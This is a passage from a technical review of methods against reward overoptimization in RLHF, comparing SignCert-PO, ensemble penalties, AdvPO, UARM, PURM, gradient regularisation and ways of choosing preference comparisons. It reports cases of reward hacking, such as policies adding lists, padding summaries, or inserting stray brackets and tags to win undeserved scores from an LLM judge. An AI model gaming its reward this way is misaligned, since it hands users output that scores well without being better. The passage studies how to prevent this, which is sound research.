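| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | **72.0%** | 69.1% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | **91.2%** | 90.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | **48.6%** | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | **50.8%** | 48.6% |

BSPO, which did best in the second row, keeps the policy among responses that the original policy could plausibly have written. SignCert-PO did no better than ordinary training there. The best competing method in the first row was AdvPO, from Zhang, Ton and colleagues' *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. AdvPO trains on one shared pessimistic reward, but it uses the reward model's training data to determine which errors are plausible, so its lower score doesn't isolate the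 effect of sharing the worst case. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code.

The 39-point gap in the first row depends on when training stops. Dr. GRPO's win rate rose to 55.8% before collapsing to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Stopping both at their peaks would have narrowed the gap to about 6 points, but finding those peaks requires the gold model. In this setting, SignCert-PO helps mainly by preventing the collapse.

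Most of the gain also seems to come from the size of the advantage alone. In the language-model experiments, the size of the advantage varied a lot between responses with low and high weights, but their distance from the group mean in feature space varied little. A version that ignored the distance and only treated small advantages as unreliable reached 54.3%, which accounts for 33 of the 39 points. Including the distance added about 6 points.

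The result for Pythia 1B also holds with other judges. With GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, SignCert-PO's summaries beat the references 78.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Dr. GRPO's. With Gemma-3-27B, which is unrelated to the other models in the experiment, the figures were 43.7% and 13.3%. Groups of 4 or 16 responses gave similar gains to groups of 8, and the method adds almost no training time.

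How well the method would work for someone without a gold model is less clear, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. SignCert-PO's win rate depended heavily on q. With Pythia 1B, it ranged from 20.3% at q = 0.1 to 60.0% at q = 0.4, but with the 1.5B Qwen model, q = 0.1 was best. The method also relies on a KL penalty. When the penalty's strength β was only 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training.

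### More preference data

If unreliable signs come from sparse data, the method should help less as the number of comparisons grows. Ono and colleagues tested this by generating up to twenty times as many comparisons for the Pythia 1B reward model. The ranges in the table cover six values of q between 0.1 and 0.5. Only the first row shows averages over several runs.

| Comparisons | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO, worst to best setting |
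|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 20.3–60.0% |
| 580,000 | 63.3% | 49.6–68.0% |
| 1.2 million | 55.3% | 66.8–77.9% |
| 2.3 million | 64.1% | 43.0–56.1% |

With five times as much data, ordinary training reached 63.3%, slightly more than SignCert-PO achieved with the original data. So SignCert-PO helped this policy about as much as several hundred thousand extra comparisons would, provided that q was well chosen. Its gain over ordinary training was larger at 1.2 million comparisons than at 580,000, so the gain doesn't shrink steadily as data is added, though this may be chance.

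With 2.3 million comparisons, ordinary training beat every setting of SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues attribute SignCert-PO's weaker results at this size to overfitting of the reward model. Yet at q = 0.4, the reward model ranked the policy's responses more accurately under SignCert-PO than under ordinary training (69.2% against 59.8%), while the win rate was much lower (43.0% against 64.1%). A policy can produce responses that the reward model ranks accurately and still learn less, so a low rate of sign errors isn't enough to show that training is going well.

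### Testing the signs against human judgement

All these tests take the correct sign from another reward model. A more direct test would fix the reward model and the policy, sample several responses to each prompt, and use Φ(z_j) to predict the probability that each advantage has the right sign. People who had no part in the original labelling would then compare the responses. If the predictions are calibrated, about 90% of the signs given a 90% probability should be right. With 100 independent responses in that group, chance would typically move the observed share by about 3 points. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show whether the predictions stay calibrated as the policy changes.

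Human votes don't reveal the sign of an advantage directly. Suppose five responses have true rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9. The mean is 2, so the response with a reward of 1 has a negative advantage, yet under the Bradley-Terry model it would win 55% of its comparisons with the other four. The researchers would therefore have to estimate the rewards from the votes before calculating the signs, and pairs with similar rewards would need many votes each.

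A simpler test is to change a response slightly, calculate the probability that the reward model's score has moved in the right direction, and ask people which version is better. This also tests the reward model's slope much more directly than comparing two unrelated responses.

Existing calibration studies test a related prediction: which of two outputs a person will prefer. *RewardUQ* explicitly aims for calibrated preference probabilities. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) groups such predictions for control tasks into ten probability ranges and compares them with the outcomes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrects the probabilities of public reward models by replacing them with the frequencies observed in half of each dataset. A reward model could pass these tests on a fixed dataset and still give many wrong signs among the policy's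 current responses, which may differ from one another much less than the outputs in the dataset do.

Other studies check the combined result of many updates. In a small blinded comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), most human judges preferred the trained policy's response on 50.7% of prompts and the original policy's on 8.7%. This is good evidence that training helped overall, but it could have helped even if many individual responses were pushed the wrong way. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the trained policy's average log-probabilities favored the response that people preferred less often than the reward model's scores did, so the policy had not learned all of the reward model's correct rankings.

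*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which introduced the TL;DR comparisons, comes closest to a direct test. It collected human judgements on pairs of summaries written by the same policy. Its larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with individual labellers 70.8% of the time on summaries from a policy that had not had reinforcement learning, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another. On summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, it agreed with them about 62% of the time. The two policies also differed in size, so training may not explain the whole drop.

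The same study asked labellers to make minimal edits that improved a summary, and then asked different people to compare the two versions. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while the human judges preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. So the reward model was nearly as good as a person at identifying small improvements, except when they went against its known bias towards longer summaries. The edited summaries were written by humans or by the policy before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how the reward model behaves later in training. The study also didn't predict sign probabilities, so it can't show whether an uncertainty estimate would have flagged the shortening edits as unreliable.

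## Can policy training avoid or discount unreliable gradients?

SignCert-PO adjusts each response's advantage according to how easily the advantage could change sign. Several other methods also leave the preference data unchanged. Some lower the reward where it looks uncertain, and others keep the rewards the same but steer the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

How much an uncertainty discount can repair depends on where it enters the calculation. As before, the update for a prompt is the sum of the responses' directions s_j, weighted by their advantages A_j. Multiplying all the advantages by the same positive factor changes the sum's length but not its direction. Multiplying each advantage by its own positive factor can also change the direction, but each response's term keeps its sign. Subtracting a different amount from each score can change those signs,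 so it can correct a push in the wrong direction or reverse a correct one.

### Penalising disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores. If the reward models give a response the scores R_1, …, R_k, with mean μ and variance σ², the policy trains on one of these:

- the mean, μ;
- the worst case, min R_i;
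- the uncertainty-weighted score, μ − λσ².

Under the third rule, the policy gradient is

E[μ(y) s(y)] − λ E[σ²(y) s(y)].

The first term raises the average score, and the second moves the policy towards responses on which the reward models agree. Suppose that one response has a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 1.5, and a second has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, their scores become 1.25 and 1.45, so the update now favours the second response.

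Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, all three rules achieved higher gold scores than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to reward hacking, but the two cautious rules did not.

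With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it, without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

### Errors that the whole ensemble makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and fitted five reward models to each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. On the TL;DR summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different summaries first out of 16 more than half the time.

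Ensembles therefore worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling on TL;DR, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for the average single model.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared errors that appeared after reinforcement learning. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, but policies trained on the ensemble, or on any one of three of its five members, wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers.

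A variance penalty can't correct errors that all ensemble members share, because these errors shift the mean without raising the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

They also found a problem with taking the minimum, because the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt can differ between reward models. If three members' constants are 0, 10 and 20, the first member nearly always gives the lowest score, so the minimum discards the other two. The median nearly always comes from the second. The mean avoids this problem because the constants still cancel out of the advantages. Eisenstein and colleagues removed most of the freedom in these constants by adding a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

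### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula. It treats a response's reward as a random quantity with distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The lowest total the adversary can reach becomes the response's reward:

min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)} = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

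If β is very large, the penalty is too high for the adversary to change p, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst case. If p is a normal distribution, the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

That last rule is only an approximation for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2, so the mean is 1.2.

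| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.20 |

At β = 0.2, the variance penalty produces a score far below anything the ensemble gave.

Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL weight from policy training as β, so that λ would not need tuning. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 for PPO, which would make λ 50, but the best λ they found for best-of-n sampling was 0.5. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that β need not equal the KL weight.

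They also show that a different starting point reverses the sign. Standard Bayesian averaging over the uncertain reward gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises a response's reward. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't justify caution. The argument for caution is that training searches for high scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is more likely to be too high than too low.

The formula also treats each response separately, so its corrections don't track uncertainty in the slope. In the worked example from the section on calculating uncertainty, the second feature had a weight of 0.51 ± 0.72. A response with f units of that feature scores 0.51f, with a variance of 0.52f². With λ = 0.5, the slope of the penalised score is

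0.51 − 0.52f.

At f = 0 the penalty leaves the slope unchanged, although the weight has a 24% chance of having the wrong sign. At f = 2 the slope is −0.53. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on a feature's scale, so whether the penalty reverses the update or does nothing can depend on a convention.

### A worst case over the weights

Like the shared penalty in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues' AdvPO trains the policy against a single worst-case set of last-layer weights, but it lets poorly measured weights change more than well-measured ones.

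For a linear layer, let f̄ be the average features of the policy's responses, minus those of reference responses to the same prompts. Take as plausible all weights w with (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ B², where ŵ are the fitted weights and H is the curvature matrix from the Laplace approximation. The lowest average score in this region is

ŵᵀf̄ − B√(f̄ᵀH⁻¹f̄),

and the weights that produce it are ŵ − B H⁻¹f̄ / √(f̄ᵀH⁻¹f̄).

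In the worked example, the fitted weights are 1.31 and 0.51. If the policy's responses have gained three units of each feature and B is 1, the worst-case weights are 1.24 and −0.17. The first weight, which is well measured, barely changes, but the poorly measured second weight becomes negative, so the update now reduces the second feature. This corrects the direction where the data are weakest, but only once the policy has moved along the uncertain feature. If the policy has gained three units of the first feature and none of the second, the second weight stays at 0.51, and the policy keeps adding to the second feature until it has gained about one unit of it.

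*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), an early version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, reports that AdvPO reduced reward hacking on TL;DR and on Anthropic's assistant dialogues without the computing resources an ensemble needs. Ono and colleagues' version of AdvPO also did much better than ordinary training with their smallest policy. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such confidence regions cover only the uncertainty due to a finite number of comparisons, not errors in the pretrained features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using the network's intermediate layers might give better estimates.

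### Discounts that can't change a sign

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* introduces UARM, which shrinks the advantages of uncertain responses. Its reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and predicts a series of quantiles for each response's rating. It uses conformal prediction, a way of checking intervals against data held back from training. For each held-back example, it counts how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles are needed to include the actual rating, and chooses the number that covers 90% of the examples. New intervals include the actual rating at least 90% of the time if new responses come from the same source as the held-back ones, which is not the case while a policy is being trained.

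UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance N_j. It estimates the real variation within a group, S, by subtracting the average noise from the variance of the scores, and sets

Ã_j = [S / (S + N_j)] · (r_j − r̄) / √S,

where r̄ is the group's ordinary mean. If all the responses are equally noisy, this is the GRPO advantage multiplied by the square root of the real share of the variance. On a prompt where 99% of the variance is noise, the advantages shrink to a tenth of their usual size. UARM therefore counteracts GRPO's habit of enlarging meaningless differences. (It probably overdoes this, because it divides the interval's full width by a factor meant for half the width, which makes the noise variance four times too large for a normal distribution.)

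Because the fraction S / (S + N_j) is positive, no advantage changes sign. In the paper's example, a reward model gives a short, useful answer 8 and a padded, repetitive one 20, and the mean of the group's four scores is 9. Under GRPO, the useful answer's advantage is −0.15 and the padded one's is +1.66. If the padded answer has a noise variance of 120 and the others have 1, UARM cuts the padded answer's advantage to +0.30 but lowers the useful answer's to −0.26, so training discourages the useful answer more strongly than under GRPO. The padded answer still inflates the mean. If the mean weighted each score by S / (S + N_j), it would be about 5.8, and the useful answer would have a positive advantage.

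The published experiments test only how well UARM predicts ratings. On the half of the test responses for which each method's predictions were most certain, UARM explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings in one dataset, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. It also did best on the other two datasets. According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper leaves tests of policy training to future work.

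Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PPO in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their reward model, PURM, learns a mean and a standard deviation for each response from ordinary comparisons, and they subtracted a multiple of the response's uncertainty from its reward. Reward hacking began after about 1,500 steps with an ordinary reward model, slightly later with an ensemble of five, and after about 3,000 steps with PURM. They judged the policies with another reward model fitted to the other half of the preference data, so it may share some of PURM's errors.

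PURM's measure of uncertainty is also questionable. It is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 if their means are equal and 0.01 if the means are 6 apart. A response with a greatly inflated score therefore overlaps very little with the others and counts as more certain than an average response.

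### Steering the policy towards flat maxima

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward as it is and try to influence where the policy ends up. Ideally they would penalise the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses, but measuring that loss would take new comparisons throughout training. They penalise the size of the policy gradient instead, maximising

J(φ) − (γ/2)‖∇J(φ)‖².

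They call this gradient regularisation. To connect it with accuracy, they assume a Gaussian policy that adds noise of a fixed size to a mean output. Suppose training ends at a flat maximum, where no small change of parameters lowers the average score by more than q. If such changes can shift the mean output by a distance D in any direction, then the inequality used earlier to bound slope error by value error shows that the slope of the average score with respect to the mean output is at most q/D + MD/2. Here M is a bound on how sharply the reward model's score bends. The reward model's slope at the mean output can be larger by at most M times the average size of the noise. So if the maximum is flat and M is small, two nearby outputs from the policy will rarely have very different scores.

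The other assumption is that the true reward is Lipschitz continuous, which means that outputs a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the reward model scores two such outputs more than K apart, and K is greater than Lδ, it must be exaggerating the difference. Its Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where P is the share of the policy's response pairs with this fault. For K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing.

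This proves that sharp differences imply errors, but not that flatness implies accuracy. A reward model that is the exact negative of the true reward is just as smooth and has no exaggerated pairs, yet it ranks every pair backwards. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that if a reward model has maxima that are flat but wrong, gradient regularisation could cause reward hacking. A small gradient would then be misleading. They saw no such case in their experiments, but the ensembles' bias toward lists might produce one, because once nearly every answer is a list, small changes to the policy hardly affect how many lists it writes.

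### How the penalty works in practice

The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it by taking the policy gradient twice:

1. Sample responses, score them and compute the policy gradient g₁.
2. Move the parameters a small distance down the slope, to φ − εg₁.
3. Compute the gradient there, g₂, using the same responses and scores.
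4. Return to φ and update along g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

If γ and ε are equal, as in the maths experiments, g₁ cancels and the update is g₂. This resembles the sharpness-aware training of image generators, which also takes its gradient at a nearby point with a lower reward. The second pass adds little time. In one experiment, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, and the penalty increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

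Step 3 is hard to reconcile with the theory. Changing the policy's parameters changes the responses it would write, and the scores of those new responses help determine the shape of the reward landscape. Reusing the old responses without correction ignores this effect. Yet with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, this shortcut did better than the exact versions. At the best penalty strength for each, it won 58.4% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 53.0% for sampling new responses and 54.6% for reweighting the old ones. These are single runs, but they suggest that the method's success doesn't depend on measuring the flatness of the reward accurately.

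### Reference resets and the link with accuracy

Gradients can also shrink without an explicit penalty on them. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies with a fairly strong KL penalty and replaced its reference policy with the current one about every 200 steps, a method taken from earlier work on training models to reason. Just after each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses all fell. They conclude that a small gradient is associated with a more accurate reward model.

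Part of that link may be mechanical. If a reward model ranks 60% of pairs correctly and always scores the two responses 2 points apart, its loss is 0.93. If the policy's responses become more alike and the gap shrinks to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.67, although ranking accuracy is still 60%. The same change lowers the reward variance, and with it the upper limit on the gradient. Measuring ranking accuracy alongside the loss would show how much of the fall in loss comes from better ranking.

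The trained policies do provide evidence that resets can help. On TL;DR, with a gold reward model as the judge, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, but a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters won about 82% of comparisons with or without them. In theory, k rounds with a KL weight of β should end at the same policy as one long round with a weight of β/k. In practice, no constant weight matched the resets, and neither did a weight that decreased on that schedule, so the result depends on how training proceeds as well as on the policy it should reach in theory.

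The main test of the explicit penalty used AlpacaFarm's instructions and Qwen 2.5 policies. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat reference responses.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
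| Gradient regularisation | **18.5%** | **29.2%** | **59.2%** |

GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the comparisons and judged the results, so these figures can't measure any difference between its preferences and people's. The 3B result also comes from a single run, with only two strengths of KL penalty tried. At 1.5B, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times, and gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. It clearly beat resets when the reward model was weak, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

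One test used school maths problems, with the correct answer as the true reward. During training, a small language model judged the answers, and the 0.5B policy learned to get undeserved high scores by adding stray brackets and tags. The gradient grew as the policy began doing this. Final accuracy was 20.7% without a penalty, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation. The judge was not fitted to human comparisons, so these methods might work differently against the weaknesses of a reward model that was.

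### Flat at the start and flat at the end

These results can be consistent with the finding that a reward model with low reward variance produces a flat objective and slow training, because the objective can be flat either where the policy does badly or where it does well. Suppose that a policy gives a good answer with probability p = σ(φ), and that good answers earn 1 and all others earn 0. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to φ is p(1 − p), which is about 0.0025 both at φ = −6, where the policy almost always fails, and at φ = 6, where it almost always succeeds. A small gradient alone therefore can't show whether the policy is failing or succeeding. Training goes well if the objective is steep enough at first for the policy to improve and levels off around the policy that training reaches.

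With one parameter, gradient regularisation multiplies the ordinary update by 1 − γJ″, where J″ is the curvature of the average score. In this example J″ is never above 0.1, so γ = 0.1 slows the climb by at most 1%. If an error in the reward model creates a false peak that rises twenty times as abruptly, as σ(20φ), the curvature near its foot reaches 38, so the multiplier falls to −2.8 and the update reverses direction. The same penalty can therefore barely affect the climb up a gentle slope and still keep the policy off an abrupt one. It can hold the policy back only before the halfway point, because beyond it the curvature is negative and the penalty speeds up the climb.

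This may be why gradient regularisation didn't visibly slow the AlpacaFarm training. In all three runs at 1.5B, it reached its stopping point sooner than the KL penalty did, although it also used a higher learning rate. Gradient regularisation can't help when the objective is flat because the reward model barely separates the policy's responses, as there is little slope to follow either way.

The penalty would also keep a policy away from a real reward peak that rises abruptly. Ackermann and colleagues concede that this could be a problem in mathematics, where the true reward may not be Lipschitz continuous. Yet when a program checked the answers to school maths problems, gradient regularisation raised the 0.5B policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%. They think it stopped the policy from concentrating on the easier reward for correct formatting, a benefit unrelated to errors in the reward.

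## Can preference data be collected or used so that slopes are learned better?

The remedies in the previous section use only existing comparisons. Engineers can also ask people for comparisons that reveal a slope, or change how the reward model learns slopes from comparisons.

### The price of a slope

Suppose people compare two outputs that lie a distance h apart. Dividing the estimated score gap by h gives an estimate of the slope between them. When choices are nearly even, n independent labels determine the gap with a standard error of 2/√n, because each label contributes information of p(1 − p) = 0.25. The standard error of the slope is then 2/(h√n), and bringing it down to 0.5 takes

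n = 16/h²

labels. That is 16 labels at h = 1 and 1,600 at h = 0.1. In the rippled reward model x + 0.02 sin(100x), the stretches that slope the wrong way are only 0.02 wide. Checking the true slope inside one of them would take about 40,000 labels.

A slope can be learned from fewer labels when the compared outputs are further apart, but only up to a point. If the slope is constant, a label is most informative when the outputs' scores differ by about 2.4, which means the better output wins 92% of the time. At wider gaps, almost everyone prefers the same output, so extra labels add little.

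Curvature usually sets a tighter limit. A pair at x and x + h measures the average slope between the two points, which can differ from the slope at x by up to ch/2 if the true reward's second derivative is never larger than c. The mean squared error is therefore at most

4/(nh²) + c²h²/4.

The first term falls as h grows and the second rises. The best h is 2/(√c · n^(1/4)), which makes the two terms equal. With c = 1, a distance of 0.71 and 64 labels give a typical error of 0.5. With c = 10, the same error requires a distance of 0.07 and 6,400 labels. Placing the two outputs on either side of x cancels most of the effect of curvature, so they can be farther apart if the curvature changes slowly.

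With the best h, halving the error takes 16 times as many labels, regardless of how many dimensions the outputs have. Under Stone's rates, it takes 16,384 times as many for ten-dimensional outputs scattered at random, because few of them land near the point of interest. Choosing where to compare avoids that waste, but the labels give the slope in only one direction at one point. A full gradient in ten dimensions takes ten times as many labels, and the policy will soon have moved away from that point.

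There is no natural measure of distance between texts, so an engineer would edit one quality of an answer and ask people which version is better. A small edit can change the reward a lot. In the summarisation study described earlier, judges preferred minimally edited summaries 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7. Measuring a gap of that size to within 0.5 takes about 30 labels.

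### Choosing comparisons for the policy's sake

Since nobody can afford to measure every slope, it makes sense to spend labels on the ones the policy is about to use. For a linear reward model, the covariance formula from the section on calculating uncertainty shows which these are. Let m list how much each feature changes, on average, as the policy's parameters move in some direction. The policy gradient in that direction has a variance of mᵀH⁻¹m. Adding one comparison whose answers differ by d in their features lowers this variance by

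a(mᵀH⁻¹d)² / (1 + a dᵀH⁻¹d), with a = p(1 − p).

The reward model predicts the probability p, so an engineer can sample many pairs from the current policy, calculate this quantity for each, and ask people to compare only the pairs that are best by this measure.

In the earlier example, the first feature's weight was 1.31 ± 0.24 and the second's was 0.51 ± 0.72. Suppose there is also a third feature, in which the compared answers never differed, so its weight is 0 ± 1. Suppose too that the parameter being trained raises the first two features by one unit each and doesn't affect the third. The table shows what one more comparison would achieve.

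| Feature in which the new pair differs | Uncertainty in the pair's score gap | Fall in the variance of the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24 | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.72 | 10% |
| Third | 1.00 | none |

A rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain score gap would choose a pair that tests the third feature, and its label would not improve this update. A later policy might start to change the third feature, so the engineer has to repeat the calculation as training proceeds. Because the calculation relies on H, it also misses any quality that the features don't represent, and no pair will look informative about that quality.

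Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, also use gradients to select data, but with a different criterion. Their method, Uncertainty-Gradient based Data Augmentation (UGDA), trains a policy with PPO on the average score of a small ensemble of reward models and stores every response the policy writes during training. It keeps the half on which the ensemble's scores vary most, then the half of those whose gradients with respect to the model's parameters point in the direction most similar to that of a set of validation examples. GPT-4 grades the remaining quarter from 1 to 5. UGDA converts these grades to each reward model's scale, refits the ensemble to them and trains the policy again.

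The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The table shows the average gold score for policies trained on 2-billion-parameter reward models.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| PPO, no new labels | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| PPO, random quarter relabelled | 0.64 | 0.60 |
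| Retrained ensemble, random quarter relabelled | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| UGDA | **0.83** | **0.80** |

Using the two filters together gave higher scores than choosing responses by variance alone, by gradient alone or at random. However, the validation examples were preferred responses from the test sets of the same dataset, which may have given UGDA an advantage in these tests. Its lead was smaller on outside benchmarks. For example, it scored 14.2 on AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure, compared with 13.1 for the next-best method.

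UGDA's gradient filter measures whether a response pushes in a useful direction, not whether that direction is uncertain. A response can pass the uncertainty filter because the ensemble's members disagree about one feature of its prompt, and pass the gradient filter because of another feature on which they already agree. Relabelling it would then do little to improve the reward model's estimate of the policy gradient. UGDA also collects grades for single responses instead of comparisons, and GPT-4's grades matched those of human labellers 84–90% of the time. The results are therefore better evidence about which responses to relabel than about what to ask people.

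### Fitting slopes to measured values

Engineers who design molecules, materials and robots face a similar problem without human judges. They fit a model, called a surrogate, to a fixed set of past designs and their measured performance, then change a design in whatever direction the surrogate slopes upward. *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) bounds how much worse the resulting designs can be when those slopes are wrong.

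Imagine two climbers who start from the same design and take k steps with learning rate η. One follows the true gradient and the other follows the surrogate's. Let ε be the largest error in the surrogate's gradient anywhere. Each step then adds at most ηε to the distance between them, and the curvature of the true function stretches whatever distance is already there by at most a factor of 1 + ηc. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance, their final performance differs by at most

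kηL(1 + ηc)^(k−1) · ε.

With η no larger than 1/k, this stays below L·e^c·ε however many steps they take. In the rippled example, L is 1, c is 0 and ε is 2. After 700 steps from x = 0.3 with a learning rate of 0.001, the climber following the true gradient reaches x = 1, while the one following the rippled gradient gets stuck at x = 0.335. The difference in reward is 0.665, and the bound is 1.4. The bound is also small for very short climbs, but only because neither climber moves far.

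The bound suggests fitting the surrogate's gradient directly, but nobody has measured the true one. The proposed algorithm, MATCH-OPT, uses the fact that the slope along the straight line between two designs must add up to the difference in their measured values. For designs x and x′ whose values differ by Δz, its loss is

(Δz − Δxᵀ ∫₀¹ ∇g_φ(x + tΔx) dt)²,

where Δx = x′ − x and g_φ is the surrogate. MATCH-OPT applies this to paths through the data along which performance keeps rising, and adds an ordinary loss on the values.

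This loss constrains slopes less directly than it appears to. Its second term equals g_φ(x′) − g_φ(x) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the loss only measures errors in value differences. The rippled model gets those differences right to within 0.04, so its exact loss is at most 0.0016 for any pair, even though its slopes are wrong.

MATCH-OPT approximates the integral from the slopes at six points along the line, and this approximation helps. A ripple that leaves the values at both ends unchanged can still change the average of those slopes. For two points 0.3 apart, the six slopes of the rippled model can imply a change that is wrong by as much as 0.55. We therefore expect the method to penalize unevenness between data points.

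Hoang and colleagues compared the gradient errors of MATCH-OPT and ordinary fitting on a four-dimensional test function, after training on points from a standard normal distribution. MATCH-OPT did no better on new points from that distribution, but it did better on points from narrower distributions. Those points cluster around the centre of the training distribution, though the researchers describe them as further from the data. The test therefore gives little evidence about slopes beyond the data's edge.

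### Small datasets

Gradient matching needs a lot of data to work well, according to Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*. Their method, OptBias, makes up for missing data with artificial functions:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the small dataset, then vary its length scale and height to get many smooth functions that resemble the data.
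2. Climb up and down each function from the known designs, recording the paths.
3. Train a surrogate so that one fitting step on any of these functions is enough to match its slopes along the paths. This is meta-learning, or training a model to adapt quickly.
4. Fine-tune the surrogate on the real data with the gradient-matching loss, and climb it.

In the tests, each method received only the worst 1% of a dataset and proposed 128 designs. The table gives the normalised score of the best design, averaged over four runs. In Ant and D'Kitty, the designs are robot bodies described by 60 and 56 numbers, and in the other two tasks they are DNA and RNA sequences. ExPT is an earlier method that also trains on artificial functions.

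| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | DNA binding | RNA 1 | Mean rank, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit and gradient ascent | 0.734 | 0.831 | 0.782 | 0.475 | 5.17 |
| MATCH-OPT | 0.859 | 0.912 | 0.438 | 0.129 | 6.92 |
| ExPT | 0.928 | **0.955** | 0.879 | 0.249 | 3.33 |
| OptBias | **0.960** | 0.947 | **0.945** | **0.503** | **1.33** |

OptBias came first on four of the six tasks and second on the other two. MATCH-OPT beat ordinary fitting on both robot tasks but lost to it on all four sequence tasks, where the climb takes place in a continuous representation of a discrete design. It may therefore also do worse than ordinary fitting on text, which is discrete too.

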